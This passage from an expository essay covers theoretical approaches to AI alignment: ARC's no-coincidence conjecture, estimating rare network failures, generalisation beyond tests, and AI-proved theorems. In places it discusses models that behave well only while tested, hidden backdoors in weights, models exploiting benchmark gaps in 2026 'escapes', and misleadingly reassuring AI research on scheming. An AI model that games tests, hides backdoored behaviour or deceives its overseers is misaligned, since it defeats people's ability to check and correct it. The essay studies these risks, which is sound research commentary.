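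This answers part of the objection by removing the formula, but it depends on people judging the small questions correctly and on a rule, agreed in advance, for deriving the big answer from the small ones. Both are plausible for checking an AI's research paper, the example Li and colleagues use. The small questions are much harder to specify for the claim "this AI won't turn on us once it can", because many would be about situations that have never happened.

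Li and colleagues also proved that their protocol is close to the best possible, since any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box needs on the order of ρ^d queries to find a flawed claim. A much more efficient protocol would have to rely on assumptions about how people judge.

### Reading the weights

People who want to check an AI can also look inside it, since they have all of its weights. Aaronson thinks this may be the clearest place for theory to contribute. He asks what anyone can learn from a network's weights in polynomial time that they couldn't learn just by running it. In the worst case, the weights can contain a backdoor that no efficient inspection can detect, and it is NP-hard even to decide whether any input makes a network output 1.

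Christiano and his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped for something better, based on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect somebody to find out why. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned Gowers's principle into a precise conjecture about circuits of reversible logic gates. Aaronson prefers to state the conjecture for neural networks.

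Suppose a network C reads 2n bits and outputs n real numbers. The outrageous coincidence is that no input makes all n outputs negative. Aaronson suggests thinking of an all-negative output as "kill all humans". If C were a random function, each output would be negative half the time, so all n would be negative for one input in 2^n. For n = 10, about 1,024 of the 1,048,576 inputs should give all-negative outputs. The chance that none does is about e^(−1024), or less than one in 10^444.

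The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier that takes the network together with a string of advice and does two things:

- For every network that has the property, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random networks, no advice makes it accept.

The verifier may accept some networks that lack the property, as long as they make up at most 1% of random networks. The advice is therefore weaker than a proof and closer to a good argument that the property probably holds. If ARC's original version required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false. NP = coNP would mean that whenever no efficiently checkable solution exists, there is a short proof that none exists.

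ARC's first attempt concerned circuits that always output 1, but a verifier could check those without any advice by trying a few random inputs. Random testing doesn't help with the all-negative version once n is large. For n = 100, only about one input in 2^100 would give the bad output, so a million tests would almost certainly find no bad output whether or not the network had the property.

ARC cares about the conjecture because a trained network is itself an outrageous coincidence. A network with random weights almost never predicts text well, but GPT-4 does. If the conjecture is true, it supports ARC's belief that such surprises have explanations that a computer can check, even if people don't understand them. ARC wants to use these explanations to calculate, for example, how often a model will fail catastrophically. If the conjecture were false, ARC said, it might lose faith in that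 belief and look for a new research direction.

Aaronson doubts the conjecture because he suspects that when a network has the property, the reason will usually be "totally inscrutable". Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, reported that in ARC's experiments, small reversible circuits with the rare property had very obvious structure that explained it. This is some evidence for the conjecture, but it reveals little about large circuits, because small ones have little room for an inscrutable explanation. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics. In 2026 ARC still described the underlying principle as a bet.

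### Which networks look random

The coincidence is outrageous only if random networks behave like random functions, and many of them don't. John Dunbar, then an undergraduate in Austin, and Aaronson worked out which ones do in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025). The answer depends on the activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted sum of inputs. In very wide random networks, outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has Gaussian mean zero (it averages to zero over a standard bell curve).

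The activation function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, fails this test because its mean is 1/√(2π), about 0.4. If two inputs start out uncorrelated, the network's responses to them have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer of ReLUs and 0.49 after two, and the correlation keeps climbing towards 1. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives nearly the same output for every input, so it would not be very surprising if no input made every output negative. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU fixes the problem. Tanh passes without adjustment, while the logistic sigmoid fails because its mean is 1/2. A purely linear function can have mean zero, but then the correlation never shrinks.

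Dunbar and Aaronson derived this using an approximation from physics that ignores small corrections for finite width. Even under that approximation, their networks are only close to independent, and making the remaining dependence exponentially small might take exponentially wide networks. ARC's reversible circuits have that stronger guarantee. So nobody has shown that e^(−1024), which is right for a random function, also holds for a random network of realistic size.

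The paper takes no position on whether the conjecture is true. Its printed version gives the network only n input bits, so a random function would have the property about 37% of the time. Aaronson's talk uses 2n bits, which makes the property rare.

### Estimating without sampling

Even if every surprising network has an explanation, someone still has to find it. Since 2025 ARC has worked on a more concrete goal, set out in *Competing with sampling*. The usual way to estimate how a network behaves on average is to run it on random inputs. Sampling is a poor way to find rare disasters, because a failure that happens once in a billion inputs probably won't show up in a million tests. ARC wants to match or beat sampling by analysing the network's weights, and it conjectures that this is always possible.

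The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls such methods mechanistic, though its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC has no clear definition of the word. The working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose we want to estimate what share of the numbers up to about a billion have an even number of prime factors. Someone who checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 that do would normally guess 52% for all of them. A mechanistic estimator starts by presuming 50% and corrects only for the 1,000 numbers it has checked, so its guess stays very close to 50%. If that presumption is badly wrong, ARC expects that someone could point out the reason and build it into the estimate.

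The best result so far is by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied the plainest kind of neural network, with random weights and bell-curve inputs, and estimated its average output without running it on any inputs. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the neurons' average activity, how they vary together, and how far their overall distribution departs from a bell curve. They proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough error, this can be faster than sampling by a factor of the network's width.

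In experiments on networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues' method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need. That many samples would usually include no such event, and guessing zero would be more accurate than estimating from them. If developers could train a model against estimates like these, it might learn to avoid a disaster that never came up in training.

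So far, though, the guarantees cover only random networks, not the trained ones that people worry about. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. Training puts structure into the weights that the estimator would have to account for. The Alignment Research Center concedes that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this kind.

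In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned in 2026 to run ARC, assessed the programme's two main assumptions separately. He thinks it is very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He also expects that if the approach fails, there is a good chance ARC will know within a year.

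### A digest of training

Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. Someone who sees only the finished weights may therefore be unable to find the structure, so ARC plans to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it appears. A full record would be enormous, so Neyman asked whether a short digest could replace it.

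Aaronson put Neyman's question in abstract terms. Let x be all the training data and random choices, and let f(x) be the trained model, which is much shorter than x. Some facts about the model may be easy to calculate from x but hard from f(x) alone, even though f(x) determines them. The question is whether there is always a digest, about as long as the model and easy to compute from x, that makes the same facts easy to calculate.

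Aaronson found a possible counterexample in the mathematics behind RSA encryption. Let N be the product of two large secret primes p and q. The "training record" is a very long number x, and the "model" is the remainder when b^x is divided by N, for a suitable fixed b. The facts to be calculated are the remainders when c^x is divided by N, for other numbers c. Anyone who has x can calculate them quickly. The remainder when x is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1) is a short digest of x that would also suffice. For example, if N is 5 × 7 = 35 and x is 1,000, the digest is the remainder when 1,000 is divided by 24, which is 16. Both 3^1000 and 3^16 leave the same remainder when divided by 35. But nobody knows how to compute this digest, or any other that would suffice, without factoring N. A quantum computer could factor N, so the example would not rule out computing a digest with a quantum computer.

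## Does theory help? Aaronson's doubts, Barak's path, the empiricists, and AI that proves theorems (2024–2026)

By late 2025 Aaronson had been looking for uses of theory in alignment for more than three years. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he called the field's recent progress "almost entirely empirical". Researchers had learned to train models on human feedback, provoke scheming and look inside a network, mostly by trial and error. He still had no systematic answer to what theorists could do, but he had "a collection of vignettes", problems where a theorist's perspective had helped or plausibly could, such as the watermark, the off-switch and ARC's conjecture.

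Part of the trouble is that theorists need a precise statement before they can start. In 2024 a reader of Aaronson's blog asked which theory problems he thought were related to AI safety. He replied that problems of the form "formalize X" are "a dime a dozen", while good conjectures about something already formalised are much rarer. His own request for a definition of an unremovable backdoor is a "formalize X" problem, while ARC's conjecture is one of the rarer kind.

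Little had changed by the autumn of 2026, when Aaronson taught a new course in Austin. In *My new course at UT Austin: AI Alignment Theory* (2026), he warned that the subject had no textbook and "no core of nontrivial theorems considered canonical by the field". He therefore ran the course as a discussion seminar, with a student presenting each reading. The first reading was a 2022 essay by Yudkowsky arguing that AI will probably kill everyone, and Aaronson joked that he was teaching "Yudkowsky Studies" as a punishment for not seeing what was coming.

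Aaronson carries on because he fears that methods that merely happen to work will stop working against a superintelligence. A reader raised a similar worry with him in 2024, pointing out that physicists could at least calculate in advance whether a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. The reader asked whether safety would always lag behind capability if AI stayed purely empirical. Aaronson agreed that this was the fear and said it was why he wanted better theory so urgently.

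### Good behaviour outside the tests

Aaronson argues that alignment can be seen as a problem of out-of-distribution generalisation. A company can train and test a model on only some inputs, but wants to know what the model will do on very different ones.

Theorists have had good theorems since the 1980s about learning when new inputs resemble the training examples. Suppose a learner chooses among a million possible rules and finds one that fits 1,840 randomly drawn examples. A rule that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs would fit all of those examples with a probability below one in 100 million, so the chance that any such rule among the million fits them all is below 1%. This gives 99% confidence that the chosen rule is right on at least 99% of inputs.

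This argument works only if the new inputs come from the same source as the examples. A model that means well and one that behaves well only while it thinks people are testing it would both pass every test, so the theorem can't be used to tell them apart, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. Aaronson presumes that any model a reputable company releases will have said in testing that it loves humans and wants to be harmless, so the question is whether it will still act that way after release.

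Neural networks often cope with unfamiliar inputs, and he would like theorems that explain why. He suggests looking at sparsity, a preference for rules that depend on few features of the input, or at maximum margins, a preference for boundaries that stay as far as possible from the examples. To be useful for alignment, such a preference would have to favour an aligned model over one that behaves well in tests but would misbehave later. It isn't obvious that either preference does this. Sparsity might penalise the extra machinery needed to recognise a test, but a very capable model may have that machinery anyway.

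### Three places to do theory

Christiano, Aaronson and Barak applied their training in theory at different kinds of institution. Christiano founded a nonprofit, ARC, which pursues its own research programme. Aaronson returned to academia and is building a group in Austin with a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He wanted the group to be "a sort of theory consulting shop", so he invited alignment researchers to send him any theory problem they came across. Neyman's question about a digest of training reached him this way.

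The consultancy is a sensible response to a shortage of precise conjectures, because the group can take them from any source. The drawback is that the answers may never combine into a larger result, whereas ARC will at least find out whether the one idea it has committed to is right. Aaronson also had a personal reason, since he never wanted a job that required him to speak for an organisation, censor himself about his main research problems or sign an agreement not to criticise anyone.

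Barak went to OpenAI, as Aaronson had, but worked closer to the company's ordinary training methods. *Thoughts on AI safety*, his post from April 2023, gives his general outlook. In it he returned to the principle that verification is easier than creation. He wrote that Terence Tao may be the best mathematician in the world, but lesser mathematicians can still referee his papers. He also quoted the computer scientist Zico Kolter's rule that an unreliable model is worth using when the time needed to check its answer is less than the time needed to produce one yourself multiplied by the chance that the model is right. If a report takes ten hours to write and the model gets it right 30% of the time, the model saves time as long as checking takes under three hours.

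Barak admitted that nobody could yet check AI output the way theorists check a prover, where more effort reliably drives the chance of error towards zero. But he worried less than many about the models themselves. He noted that Anthropic had trained one model on about 100 billion tokens of text but only about 100,000 human judgments, and concluded that nearly all of its intelligence came from the text. He saw the model underlying a chatbot as an imitation "of all of humanity" and thought it a mistake to treat it as an agent. People could build many agents on top of it, some of them malicious, but the good ones would use the same model.

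That argument gets weaker as companies do more reinforcement learning, because a model then learns more from pursuing goals and less from imitating text. Barak's best-known alignment work at OpenAI relies partly on reinforcement learning. He and other researchers developed deliberative alignment, a method the company published in December 2024. A model first answers difficult requests with access to the text of a safety policy, explaining its reasoning. Engineers then train it to reason the same way without the text. In a second stage, another model that can read the policy scores the answers, and reinforcement learning pushes the first model towards higher scores. The method uses an idea theorists like, that checking an answer is easier than producing one, but no theorem shows what the model will do on unfamiliar requests.

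### The case for experiments

The researchers who are most optimistic about experiments argue that alignment has turned out to allow many attempts. Leike, who recruited Aaronson and now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, told Transformer for *No, alignment isn’t solved* that safeguards can evolve "incrementally with our models". Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the research groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research, left his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks that models improve too smoothly, and cost too much to train, for any one model to gain a decisive advantage over everybody else. If he is right, people can fail many times and learn from it.

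Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, argued for building "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to see how easily misalignment arises and which remedies work. Biologists study fruit flies for similar reasons. Many early demonstrations of misalignment came from such work.

None of these three was arguing against theory. But if they are right, there is less need for theory, since it is most valuable where people can't safely learn from mistakes. The theorems are also limited, because the best guarantees from ARC and from Aaronson's group cover only random networks. Even Christiano thinks AI will probably overtake ARC's researchers before they reach their most ambitious goals.

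Aaronson has given another argument for experiments. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within days. Aaronson concluded that safety researchers' bad feelings would never bring about a pause, and that only dramatic evidence could, either from real life or a controlled experiment. He therefore gave more weight to research on dangerous capabilities, relative to other safety work, than he had before. A theorem would probably not have the same effect on a board or a government as dramatic evidence.

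The optimists acknowledge a limit to their argument. Leike said researchers were still working "on easy mode", because the models weren't really superhuman yet. Hubinger agreed that overseeing systems smarter than people was the crucial problem. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, said the basic methods of oversight had worked better than he expected, but that many things would start to break down with very superhuman models. So they share Aaronson's fear about methods that merely work. The remaining dispute is whether there will be enough warning before the methods fail.

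Irving, a co-inventor of debate and now chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, argued in October 2025 that nobody knows how hard alignment is, and described two extreme possibilities. He borrowed the idea from the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds we might live in, depending on which problems are hard.

In the world Irving calls Adversaria, alignment is a security problem. Training produces capable systems that find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so a defence has to withstand the worst a system can do. A single weak point can be fatal, and a partial solution may be harmful because it makes people feel safe. In Basinland, training is more like a landscape with several valleys. If developers get a model close enough to a good valley, further training and help from AIs will take it the rest of the way.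 Developers can tolerate errors, and several partial solutions can add up to a complete one.

Theory would be useful for different things in each. In Adversaria, theorists would need to provide guarantees like those of cryptography, which hold against every efficient attacker. This is roughly what the debate theorists are trying to do. Such strong guarantees would be unnecessary in Basinland, where a theorist would be more useful working out which data and rewards lead to a good valley and how wide it is. That work is closer to Aaronson's question about generalisation.

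Experiments on today's models may not reveal whether we are in Adversaria or Basinland. In either world, a weak model would fail in ways that people catch and correct. The escapes in the summer of 2026 look a little like Adversaria, since the models exploited the gap between passing a benchmark and being good at the task. But people noticed, so a believer in Basinland could fairly call the escapes ordinary errors.

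Irving had further reasons for bringing in theorists. He estimated that people had put only a few thousand person-years into alignment, mostly on a handful of approaches. He also noted that in theoretical computer science, a single idea has sometimes made a problem that looked hopeless manageable. Public-key cryptography rests on a few such ideas. If somebody shows that alignment is fundamentally hard, governments and companies can use that result when they decide how fast to develop AI.

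### AI proves the theorems

During the debate over whether theory could help with AI, AI models became very good at theory. In August 2026, after an OpenAI model had solved ten more open problems, Aaronson wrote that it was "pretty clearly the last year" of mathematics and theoretical computer science in their familiar style. He thought AI would soon do anything people would expect of him better than he could, and that what he could still offer would have to come from 45 years of memories and disappointments.

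On October 6 OpenAI released 372 results at once. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson reported that they included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to find even slightly better approximations than the best known methods give. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. According to Aaronson, OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems and solved roughly one in ten, using about three hours of heavy computation per solved problem.

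The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture followed a month later. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed it in 2009. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. They conjectured that if such a polynomial has low degree and isn't nearly constant, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on its value.

The conjecture matters for quantum computing because the probability that a quantum algorithm outputs yes is a polynomial of this kind. If the algorithm looks up T bits of its input, the degree is at most 2T. An ordinary computer can look up the most influential bit, then the most influential remaining bit, and so on until the polynomial is almost constant. It can then predict the quantum algorithm's likely output. So if the conjecture is true, ordinary computers need at most polynomially more lookups than quantum ones to answer yes-or-no questions on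 most inputs.

The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture using an unreleased Anthropic model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson was pleased to have been right and disappointed that people hadn't proved it first. He had not yet understood the proof and said he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. He believed the proof because experts had gone through it and it came with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

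Bigger results followed within weeks. Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Anthropic's models had proved the hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. According to his *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), on November 23 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that theorists had long considered a warm-up for it. Two days later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

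A person reading one line a second without a break would need about 200 days to get through the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a simple program can check it, however clever or untrustworthy the AI that wrote it. When OpenAI's alignment team recruited Aaronson, it hoped for something very close to this, a way for a weak checker to verify what a powerful AI has found. In 2023 Barak had pointed to formal proofs as one way for AI to make its work checkable. The approach works so well here because mathematicians have an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis to check the proof against, which alignment still lacks.

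A certificate also doesn't explain anything. Henry Yuen, a quantum complexity theorist, had spent years on one of the problems OpenAI's model solved in the summer. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), he wrote that he presumed the proof was correct but couldn't see why anyone would have tried that approach, and that the Lean version gave him no understanding. He thought theorists would have a hard job keeping AI's abilities "intelligible to humankind".

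So far, people have managed to follow these proofs with help. Moshkovitz first found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI. Aaronson reports that about three weeks later, after studying it with several colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, she gave two whiteboard talks on the proof. Blanc, Docter and colleagues used Anthropic's public models to help them understand the argument they explain in four main steps in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026). Both cases are good signs for Barak's view that people can follow discoveries they couldn't have made. But experts needed weeks to understand each result, and Aaronson expects that understanding the rest could take years.

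### Choosing what to prove

For alignment, these abilities change the value of the two kinds of problem Aaronson distinguished in 2024. A theorist with a precise conjecture can now hand it to an AI and may have an answer the same day. Some of the new results are in the theory that debate grew out of. Yuen's problem was whether cheating provers do exponentially worse when a verifier plays many rounds of a quantum game at once. In November Yupan Liu used AI to help prove that a quantum verifier who exchanges only two messages with a prover can decide every problem in PSPACE. ARC's conjecture is precise enough for an AI to attempt, although ARC suspects the usual axioms can't settle it.

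AI can also disprove assumptions that alignment theory relies on. In October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic puzzles. The theorems on watermarks and backdoors rest on other unproved assumptions, some about specific lattice problems, and Aaronson expects some algorithms found by AI to break cryptography now in use. A proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't establish those assumptions, because it would show only that some instances of a problem are hard, while cryptography needs random instances to be hard.

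AI hasn't made it easy to decide which statement to prove. A Lean certificate would not have caught the flaw in the lattice-based backdoor of 2022, because the theorem covered only how well the backdoor was hidden, not whether the key was useful. Similarly, an AI could have correctly settled the version of ARC's conjecture printed in Dunbar and Aaronson's paper, which had too few input bits, without revealing much about the question ARC cares about.

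In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make this central to their case against leaving alignment research to AI. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones that have no clear test of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because people systematically misjudge the answers. These include deciding whether an experiment on one model reveals anything about another, and combining many such findings into one estimate of how dangerous a new model is.

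Suppose an AI writes ten papers, each giving evidence that the next AI isn't scheming. As a made-up example, say that scheming and honesty seem equally likely beforehand, and that each paper is certain to be reassuring if the next AI is honest but has a 50% chance of being reassuring if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance of scheming to about one in 1,000. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption and would have been reassuring either way, the chance of scheming is about 9%, even though no paper contains a mistake in its reasoning.

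Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make such errors harder to find, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI also makes mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested. Most sciences eventually correct errors of judgment by trying things out, but here the correction could come after a company has released a dangerous model.

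Debate was supposed to help with this kind of judgment. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing versions can, because these versions break a claim into steps of a deductive argument and have no good way to combine uncertain findings that depend on one another. The group still wants to improve such methods and test them on questions that experts can answer but the judges can't.

Aaronson's open questions about watermarking ideas and unremovable backdoors both need this sort of judgment. An AI could propose a hundred definitions for each, but somebody would still have to recognise the one that captures what people want from a watermark or an off-switch. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect the wrong definitions to look convincing.
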